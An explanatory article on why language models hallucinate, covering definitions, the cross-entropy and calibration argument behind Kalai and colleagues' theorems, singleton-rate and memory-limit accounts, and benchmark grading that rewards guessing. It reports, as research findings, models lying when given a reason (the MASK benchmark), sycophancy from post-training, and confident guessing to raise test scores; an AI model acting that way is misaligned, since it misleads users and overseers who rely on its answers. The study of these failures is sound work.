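# Why All Large Language Models Hallucinate, and How Far Users Should Trust What They Say

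## What is a hallucination, and how is a language model trained?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. All of them sometimes hallucinate, which means they state something plausible but false as fact.

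In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate hallucination by asking three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai is the paper's first author and works at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon University, 2002. DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, Meta's model, gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001. ChatGPT named the right university, but otherwise the three answers were right only about the general field.

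In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers asked language models what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Anthropic's Claude gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund listed on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials of that name are not PGGB. No model replied that it did not know. One organization that does use the initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

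In each test, the researchers asked the models a single question in 2025, and the models answered without searching the web. These tests are enough to show the kind of error and that rival companies' products share it, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

### What the word covers

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The definition implies that the model presents the statement as fact. A reply such as "I'm not sure, but it may be the Production Guild" is not a hallucination even if the guess is wrong, because the reader can tell from the wording that it needs checking.

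Not all researchers define hallucination this way. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include or exclude hedged answers, which is worth checking before comparing two rates.

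A statement also has to be false about something, either the text the user supplied or the world outside it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with an invented news article in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A summary in which the company beats expectations contradicts the article, and a reader can catch the mistake by comparing the two. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination. In another of the paper's examples, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. This is an extrinsic hallucination, and the reader needs an outside source to catch it. The dissertation titles and the expansions of PGGB are also extrinsic hallucinations.

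The same answer can be right by one of the two standards and wrong by the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, describes a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document, and it is the wrong answer because the question was about the document.

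Hallucination is also distinct from lying. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a standard definition of a lie: a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept as true. Whether a program has beliefs is contested, so they use a practical test. They first give the model a reason to misstate a fact, for example by asking it to draft a press statement. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the earlier statement contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so the two failings do not always rise and fall together. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction when they describe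 hallucinations as unintentional falsehoods. The dissertation answers fit that description. Nobody had given the chatbots a reason to mislead, and one widely used chatbot gave OpenAI's researchers three different wrong titles, which would be unlikely if it were concealing a settled answer.

A reasoning error is a different kind of mistake, in which the model has all the information it needs but goes wrong while working towards the conclusion. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that correctly divides both sides of an equation by 2 and then writes x = 4, which does not follow from its previous step. The survey classifies this as a type of hallucination called "logical inconsistency". It seems more useful to distinguish the two, because a reader can find a reasoning error by redoing the steps but can't discover that a dissertation doesn't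 exist by rereading the answer.

Papers differ on whether a false answer that matches the training text is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and which, asked about the latest Summer Olympics, answers Tokyo. That answer became wrong after the Paris games of 2024, but it matches the training text, so they call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. They also don't count a copied error as a hallucination if some part of the training text supports it. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, use the word more broadly. They sort hallucinations by likely origin: training text recalled wrongly, false statements already in the training text, and fabrication. The taxonomy behind *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also includes outdated knowledge and reasoning failures among the causes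 of hallucination.

This dispute makes little difference to users, since the answers are all false and look alike, but it matters a good deal for explaining the errors. Newer documents would correct an outdated answer, and cleaner training text would prevent a copied one. Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns falsehoods that would appear even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Some authors prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because a language model has no perceptions that could go wrong. Confabulation is a clinical term for false accounts that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. Others prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, because a model produces true and false statements by the same process.

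Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" more narrowly. They put each question to a model in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, and also vary the instructions and settings. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from the finding that people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. About ten paraphrases were enough to make the labels fairly stable. Kim and colleagues point out that the confabulation label is always provisional, because another rewording might still produce the right answer.

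### How a model learns from text

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. The name DEEPSEEK becomes four tokens: D, EEP, SEE and K. As a result, a model can make mistakes about the spelling of a word that the user has just typed. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the name letter by letter and reached the correct count of one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the division into tokens is part of the difficulty.

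Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token on its list as the next one. Multiplying these along a text gives the model's probability for the whole of it:

p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The hat marks the model's probabilities, while p without the hat stands for how often texts occur in the source of the training data. To write an answer, the software picks a next token, usually with some randomness weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This randomness is one reason a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

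Pretraining is the first stage of training, and by far the largest in the amount of text. It adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, so that the model gives more probability to the text that people actually wrote. The quantity that pretraining minimises is the cross-entropy loss:

L(p̂) = E_{x∼p}[−log p̂(x)]

The loss is the average, over texts x drawn from the training source, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives x. A text with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and less probable texts add more.

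Suppose each word in the text "Snow is white" is one token, and the model gives "Snow" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "is" a probability of 0.5 after "Snow", and "white" a probability of 0.4 after "Snow is". The whole text has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, and its loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91. If training raises the probability of "white" to 0.8, the text's probability doubles to 0.04 and its loss falls to about 3.22.

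Nothing in this calculation refers to the colour of snow. If the collection had contained "Snow is black", the same arithmetic would have rewarded "black". OpenAI makes the point by contrast with older kinds of machine learning: pretraining supplies examples of fluent language, with no label on any statement to mark it as true or false. (That an entirely truthful collection would still leave a model prone to errors is a further claim, and it needs a proof.)

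After pretraining, the model is called a base model, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may write four more questions, as an exam paper would. Its information stops at a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training collection ends. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* adds that the model learns the collection's errors and biases along with its knowledge.

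Base models also tend to be well calibrated, and much of the argument about hallucination depends on this property. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted events happen. The standard illustration, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she forecasts 20%, and so on. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. For a language model, the probabilities may be ones it states in words ("I am 70% sure") or ones implied by the probabilities it assigns to the next token.

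The cross-entropy loss pushes the implied probabilities towards calibration, because the average loss is lowest when they match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that in the training collection the words "Snow is" lead to "white" 80% of the time and to "falling" 20% of the time. A model that gives "white" 0.8 and "falling" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 on that word. Giving each word 0.5 raises the loss to 0.69. Giving "white" 0.99 and "falling" 0.01 raises it to 0.93, because the loss is very large whenever "falling" appears.

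Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of extending it. They ask people to compare alternative answers and adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. They also give it tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, and reward success. Post-training can teach abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer, and it reduces some kinds of falsehood, including common misconceptions that the base model learned from its training text. *A practical risk framework* warns that it can also lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Post-training may worsen calibration too. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the reward-based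 part of post-training. Models still hallucinate after post-training, and one proposed reason is that the tests developers use to judge them reward guessing.

### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims about large language models need different evidence: that all of them hallucinate, that they all do so equally, and that none can ever stop. The first is about the systems that exist now, and because they all go through pretraining, there is some reason to expect it to be true. The second is about rates. It doesn't follow from a shared training method, because models differ in what they learned and in how readily they abstain, and OpenAI already describes its GPT-5 model as having significantly fewer hallucinations. The third is about every system that anyone might build, including one that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. In a single post, OpenAI calls hallucination a fundamental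 challenge for all large language models but denies that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that a model can abstain.

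## Why does learning to predict text produce false statements?

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to predict text well will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They released the argument as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The theorem numbers used here are from the *Nature* version and differ from those in the preprint.

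In their post for general readers, Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given millions of labelled photos. If each photo were labelled with the animal's birthday instead, even the most advanced program would keep making mistakes, because a photo doesn't show when the animal was born. Large language models likewise rarely make mistakes in spelling or matching brackets, because these follow patterns. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only guess it if the training text doesn't mention it.

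### From writing statements to judging them

The proof compares producing valid statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid. Researchers have long understood why programs fail at sorting. If producing valid statements is at least as hard, those reasons apply to language models too.

Let X be the set of all plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood, while "I don't know" belongs to V. Kalai and colleagues assume that X is finite and that all the training text comes from V. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in E.

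In the sorting task, called "Is it valid?", half of the texts come from the training source, so they are valid. The other half are picked uniformly at random from E, the set of errors. A program learning this task gets more help than pretraining gives, because it sees labelled examples of both kinds, while pretraining supplies only valid texts.

Any language model can do the sorting. Take the probability that the model gives to a text, and accept the text if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Otherwise reject it. Let err_iiv be the share of texts that this rule puts on the wrong side. Theorem 1 holds for any language model whatever:

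err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

A small invented case makes the terms easier to follow. A town has 1,000 residents, and every text states one resident's birthday. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The training source mentions all residents equally often, but the training collection happens to include only 800 of their birthdays. Suppose the model gives each of those 800 true statements its correct probability of 1/1,000. That leaves a probability of 0.2 for statements about the other 200 residents. Nothing in the collection favours one date over another for them, so the model spreads the 0.2 evenly over 200 × 365 = 73,000 statements, and each gets 1/365,000.

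The threshold is 1/364,000, so the sorting rule accepts the 800 statements from the collection and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are the 200 true birthdays it rejects. These are a fifth of the valid statements, which make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The factor of 2 in the formula brings this back to 0.2.

The ratio |V|/|E|, here 1/364 or about 0.003, allows for lucky guesses. For a yes-or-no question, which has one right answer and one wrong one, the ratio would be 1 and the formula would guarantee nothing.

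The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold with the share of the source text those statements make up. Both are 0.8 in the town, so δ is zero. The formula therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 0.2 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The true rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The general proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each false text above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the sorting error but more than 1/|E| to the model's error rate, so the model's errors there are at least twice the sorting errors. Below the threshold, the sorting errors are the valid texts that the rule rejects, and twice their weight in the test equals the share of the source text that lies below the threshold. The model gives this region the same total probability, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of that probability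 can go to valid texts, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to false texts.

Theorem 2 extends the result to answers to prompts. It has the same form but replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound if δ is large, so the argument also needs a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues base that expectation on the cross-entropy loss.

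Let T be the set of texts above the threshold, and suppose the model gives T a total probability of 0.6 although 70% of the source text falls in it. Now multiply the probability of every text in T by the same factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(T) ln s + ln(1 − p̂(T) + s p̂(T))

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), which is −0.1 here, so raising s slightly lowers the loss. At s ≈ 1.56, the model's probability for T reaches 0.7, and the loss has fallen by about 0.02. The size of the slope at s = 1 is δ. If δ isn't zero, some simple rescaling would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached even a local minimum.

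This step is an argument about what training should do, not a proof that it does. It depends on the assumptions that the model is flexible enough to imitate the rescaling and that training finds the improvement. Anyone with samples of the training text could check by comparing how often training texts and generated texts fall above the threshold, but companies rarely publish their training text.

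Indirect evidence comes from models whose weights researchers can run. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. For nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence, this confidence was close to how often the most common answer was right, on both trivia and mathematics questions. The match was about as close in models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as in much larger ones.

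Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result much as the rescaling argument does, saying that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment that pretraining would probably make. They add the condition that the model must be able to predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. Base models became badly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first, because the answer then depended on reasoning they had not yet written. They were underconfident, in that their most common answer was nearly always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. Confidence in answers is not the same quantity as δ, but these results make a small δ plausible for short factual questions.

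### Models that never make errors

A language model could avoid producing falsehoods in several ways. It could always reply "I don't know". It could recite a randomly chosen training text, which is true if all the training text is true. Or it could be a perfect predictor, whose probabilities match the source exactly. In a December 2025 talk on the work, Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's three co-authors, raised the first of these as an objection to his own summary of the theorem. Theorem 1 applies to all three models, and the town example shows why none of them contradicts it.

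The reciting model gives each of the 800 statements in the collection a probability of 1/800 and everything else zero. The statements above the threshold now have a total probability of 1, although they make up only 80% of the source text, so δ is 0.2. This cancels the 0.2 from the sorting errors, so the formula no longer guarantees any errors. The model avoids errors, but its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to every true statement about the other 200 residents.

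The model that always says "I don't know" is further off. If the phrase never occurs in the source, δ is 1, and the loss is again infinite.

The perfect predictor has a δ of zero and makes no sorting errors, so under the formula its error rate can be zero. But no training method could produce it from a collection that lacks 200 of the birthdays. Real collections are finite, and matching the source exactly would take an impractical amount of text.

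A model that gives all 365,000 statements the same probability also has a δ of zero, because no statement is above the threshold, yet it is wrong 99.7% of the time. According to the theorem, a calibrated model can't avoid errors if it lacks the information that separates true statements from false ones.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text reduces false statements only a little, because a base model learns to use the phrase as often as the writers of that text did. They wrote it when they didn't know something, which has little to do with what information the model lacks.

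### Why the result covers every company's base model

The proof uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to whole texts. It does not depend on the number of parameters or on the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots.

The proof also does not depend on the model writing one word at a time, even though a model that has started a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" needs a date to finish it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) explains why. Any set of probabilities for whole texts can be rewritten as probabilities for each next word, and the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its words, so the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Writing in order may still cause extra errors for computational reasons, because a model may start a sentence that is hard to finish truthfully.

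A model trained to predict text can produce false statements when its predictions are used as assertions. Kalai and Vempala imagine a post saying that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction. A program that uses the same probabilities to compose whole posts will produce plausible but false reports of what people ate. Any model pretrained to match the distribution of human text has this tendency, whatever its design. How often it produces such falsehoods depends on err_iiv, its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid, which in turn depends on what the training text contains.

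### Facts that appear only once

The share of missing birthdays in the town was known in advance. Nobody can count what is missing from a real training collection, but researchers can estimate it with a method that began with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a collection has ten birthday statements: four about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about a baker, a librarian and a plumber. Someone who had read any nine of them would find a new person in the tenth only if it was about the baker, the librarian or the plumber. That is true of three statements in ten, so the Good–Turing estimate is that the next statement from the same source has about a 30% chance of being about someone new.

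Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples that state a fact found only once the singleton rate, or sr. Examples that say "I don't know" don't count as statements of a fact. Theorem 3 applies this rate to "arbitrary facts", meaning facts for which every possible answer was equally likely beforehand and one answer is no guide to another. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

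err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The theorem relies on the fact that what a model has learned can't depend on answers missing from its training text. The missing birthdays might as well be drawn at random after training, so no method can predict them.

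The singleton rate matters because it indicates how many similar facts are missing from the collection. The model won't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model with a perfect memory would recall the baker's birthday after one reading.

Both versions of the paper illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The exact formula guarantees somewhat less. The proof in the *Nature* supplement by Kalai and colleagues arrives at a margin of 6 ln(300N)/√N, which they round up to the (35 + 6 ln N)/√N of the preprint, so the constants agree. With sr = 0.20, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, a collection of 100 million examples gives

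0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 = 0.180

or 18%. For one million examples the last deduction grows to 0.118, and the guarantee falls to 7.7%. Below roughly 330,000 examples the formula guarantees nothing.

These lower figures don't mean that a smaller collection produces a more truthful model. The deduction is a safety margin against an unrepresentative sample. Theorem 3 also has a second half, which describes a calibrated method that memorises every answer it has seen and, for the rest, picks at random whenever it does not abstain. The error rate of that method stays close to the singleton rate:

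| Training examples | Error rate guaranteed for any method, if δ = 0 | Ceiling for the memorising method |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Once a collection is big, miscalibration affects the guarantee much more than sample size does. With 100 million examples, a miscalibration δ of 0.1 would cut the guarantee from 18% to 8%.

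The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of a real collection. Kalai and Vempala, who proved an earlier version of the bound without prompts or abstentions, give two reasons to expect many singletons even in text gathered from the whole web. First, developers remove duplicates from their collections. Second, in many kinds of data, a steady share of items occurs exactly once however large the sample grows. For example, the minutes of a public meeting may record details that appear nowhere else.

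The theorem also assumes that users' questions cover the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect more errors when the assumption fails. That seems right for someone asking about obscure relatives, but a user who asks only about famous people should see fewer errors.

### A test with controlled data

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania tested the relationship by building training collections in which they could set the singleton rate. They began with a bigram model, a very simple language model that chooses each item based only on the one before it. They trained it on 10,000 film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They counted a generated record as a hallucination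 if the combination was false, such as *Dune: Part Two* with Christopher Nolan as its director.

As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A rate of 50% doesn't contradict the theory, because miscalibration, which the theory subtracts from the singleton rate, also rose. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to which quantities should move together and didn't check it exactly.

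They then further trained four small transformer models released in 2019 and 2020, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family. The training text was a collection of invented biographies, each giving a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer, and the singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8% across collections. Collections with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. But because the number of examples was fixed, those collections also described fewer people and repeated each one more often, so the models may have done better partly because they had less to memorise.

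In a second experiment, Miao and Kearns changed δ but kept the singleton rate fixed. They repeated some of the training data to make the model overconfident about it. In the smaller T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This supports the claim that there is a trade-off between keeping a model calibrated and reducing its hallucinations.

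In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how well the method would work on them. The GPT-2 result is compatible with Theorem 1, which implies that a model lacking information must be miscalibrated to avoid errors, but not that every kind of miscalibration reduces them. Repetition may also make the model bring up the repeated facts unprompted.

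Kalai and colleagues say this study largely corroborates their theory. It is the most direct test of the singleton bound so far, but it used small models and highly regular text, and the transformer experiments added facts to models that were already pretrained. The published paper lists its reviewers by initials and institution, and they appear to have been Kalai and Vempala.

### When memory is the limit

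Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton bound does not readily explain them. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear many times on the web, in reference lists, CVs and library catalogues. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low. Kalai and Vempala suggested that a model might lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else.

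Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, develop a theory that explains hallucination by limited memory. They assume a "closed world", in which every claim absent from the training data counts as false. This removes the central difficulty in Kalai and colleagues' account, which is that a model has to guess about facts it wasn't trained on. Here the model only has to recognise the facts it was trained on and reject everything else, and its training includes labelled false claims. With unlimited memory, it could do this perfectly.

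Guo and Li prove how a model with limited memory can best store facts that are random and very rare among plausible claims, when it is scored with a logarithmic loss like the one in pretraining. The only optimal solution gives all true facts the same high confidence, gives exactly that confidence to a fraction q of the false claims, and gives the other false claims zero. Forgetting some facts or becoming unsure about all of them would be a worse use of the memory. The optimal solution needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory for each fact.

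A clerk would behave in the same way if she remembered only the last three digits of each customer's seven-digit phone number, which takes about ten bits per customer. She would accept every correct number, but she would also accept one in a thousand of all possible numbers. For each customer, that includes 9,999 wrong numbers, which she would have no reason to trust less than the right one. Being stricter wouldn't help, because any standard that excluded the wrong numbers would also exclude the right one. She would have to remember more digits or look the number up.

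Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave most false strings low scores, but some false strings scored as high as the true ones, as the theory predicts. When Guo and Li changed the training to put more weight on recognising true strings, the models accepted more false ones. They repeated the test with Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters, using 10,000 invented 13-digit numbers and 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs) in separate runs. Across twelve runs, the model's memory use came within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for its level of error. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off.

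The two theories differ over what a model would need to stop producing false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the fact is missing from the training text, and that a model that recognised the gap could abstain. Guo and Li argue that the fact was in the text, but the model's compressed record of it also matches false claims, so the model's own confidence can't separate true claims from false ones. Both theories could be true of the same model. The first would explain why it invents birthdays for obscure people, and the second why it invents titles of articles. Miao and Kearns's results fit either theory, because their collections with fewer singletons also had fewer facts to store.

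Guo and Li's theory is the more idealised of the two as an account of chatbots. It describes a model that judges claims rather than composes answers, and it assumes that the facts have no pattern at all. It also leaves open how much memory a commercial model devotes to such facts. Guo and Li expect this to be far less than the total parameter count suggests, because grammar and reasoning also take up memory and lower the loss more.

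### Other sources of error

Some errors occur because the model represents the problem badly, even though the training text contains everything it needs. Counting the letters in a word that the model receives as multi-letter tokens is one example. Kalai and colleagues give a cleaner one from the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", and then do the same for a sentence that begins with "He". By the time it reaches the gap, the two words it can use are "out of" in both cases. Whatever probabilities it assigns, it will be wrong at least half the time on average. This is Corollary 1, and it follows from Theorem 4, which covers questions with exactly one right answer among C choices:

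err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

Here opt(G) is the lowest sorting error that any model of the given type can reach. For the trigram model it is 1/2, and C is 2, so the bound is 1/2. The formula doesn't include δ, so these errors don't depend on calibration. More training text of the same kind wouldn't help the trigram model, but a better design would. Modern models handle this sentence correctly.

Unfamiliar questions also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Some models get this wrong, possibly because the training text seldom contains the question in that form. Prompts that rest on a false assumption can cause errors too. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins to list the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami". No model can complete the list truthfully because these elves don't exist.

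Other questions are too hard to compute. A model without the key can decrypt a securely encrypted message only by luck, although "I don't know" would still be a valid reply.

Finally, real training text contains falsehoods, and base models repeat them. Kalai and colleagues deliberately leave this cause out of their theorems. Since their bounds hold for error-free text, they expect models trained on ordinary text to have even higher error rates.

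### Which claims are safe and which are risky

Given these causes, the risk of a false statement should depend much more on the kind of claim than on how difficult it sounds. The name of a distant country's capital appears many times in the training text, even though it may seem obscure to the person asking.

| Kind of claim | Expected risk in a base model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, grammar, matching brackets | Low | Consistent patterns with many examples |
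| Capitals of countries, Einstein's birthday | Low | The training text repeats the fact often |
| Simple arithmetic | Low in principle | A rule settles the answer, though a model may apply the rule badly |
| Titles and authors of publications | Low by the singleton bound, high in practice | Often repeated, but possibly too many to store exactly |
| Birthdays, death dates and careers of little-known people | High | Many such facts appear once or never, and no pattern predicts them |
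| Details of local meetings and private events | High | Same reason |
| Phone numbers, ISBNs and other long identifiers | High | Random digits that take a lot of memory to store exactly |
| Letter counts | High without step-by-step working | Tokens hide the individual letters |
| Questions with a false assumption | High | No true answer of the expected form exists |
| Popular misconceptions | High | The training text itself contains the error |

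The table describes base models, which few members of the public use. Theorem 1 holds for any language model, including a finished assistant, but it yields a high error rate only where δ is small, and δ is expected to be small because of the cross-entropy loss. Post-training optimizes for other goals and can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should decline to answer where a faithful imitation of its training text would give a date. Their result also differs from the general impossibility theorems, which claim that no language model could ever be free of hallucination. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could, in principle, bring the rate down to zero.

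## Why does later training not remove the false statements?

The theorems about base models don't rule out an assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks the information, because post-training doesn't have to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that many techniques reduce hallucination. They think much of it survives because developers choose between models by their test scores, and most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. They describe language models as "always in exam mode", whereas people learn outside school that a confident mistake can do more harm than admitting ignorance.

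### When a guess pays

Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove in Observation 1 that some guess always has a better expected score than "I don't know". The question has a correct answer and the list of possible answers is finite, so at least one answer must have a probability above zero. The result also covers models that search the web, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

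Now suppose that each error costs L points. Answering earns

p − L(1 − p)

on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than t = L/(1 + L), the correctness threshold. The table gives the average score for two guesses at four penalties. Abstaining scores zero in every row.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Guessing a stranger's birthday (p = 1/365) | A hunch that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
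| 0 | 0% | +0.003 | +0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −3.00 |

Guessing a birthday raises a model's expected score only when wrong answers lose no points. On a test of 10,000 birthday questions graded this way, a model that always guessed would score about 27 points and state about 9,973 false birthdays, while a model that always abstained would score zero.

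A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, it makes sense to answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues note that some school and university exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long worked this way.

### How popular tests grade "I don't know"

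In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests behind four influential leaderboards. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining.

| Test | Method of grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Answer must be equivalent to the official one | None |
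| IFEval | A program checks whether the text follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | A software fix must pass the project's tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or equivalence to the official answer | None |
| WildBench | A language model marks replies to real users from 1 to 10 | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which would probably include "I don't know", but 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

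*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same pattern in four other well-known tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K). It adds that even a random choice beats abstaining on a multiple-choice test, but random text almost never scores on open questions, so in practice guessing on them helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

The survey is good evidence about grading but weaker evidence about the cause of factual hallucinations, because several of the tests have little to do with recalling facts. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas in a summary, and it isn't obvious that this teaches a model to invent birthdays. Some tests also give credit for declining to guess. In one BBQ question, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of an explosion, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is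 that nobody can tell. But such tests rarely count towards the headline scores.

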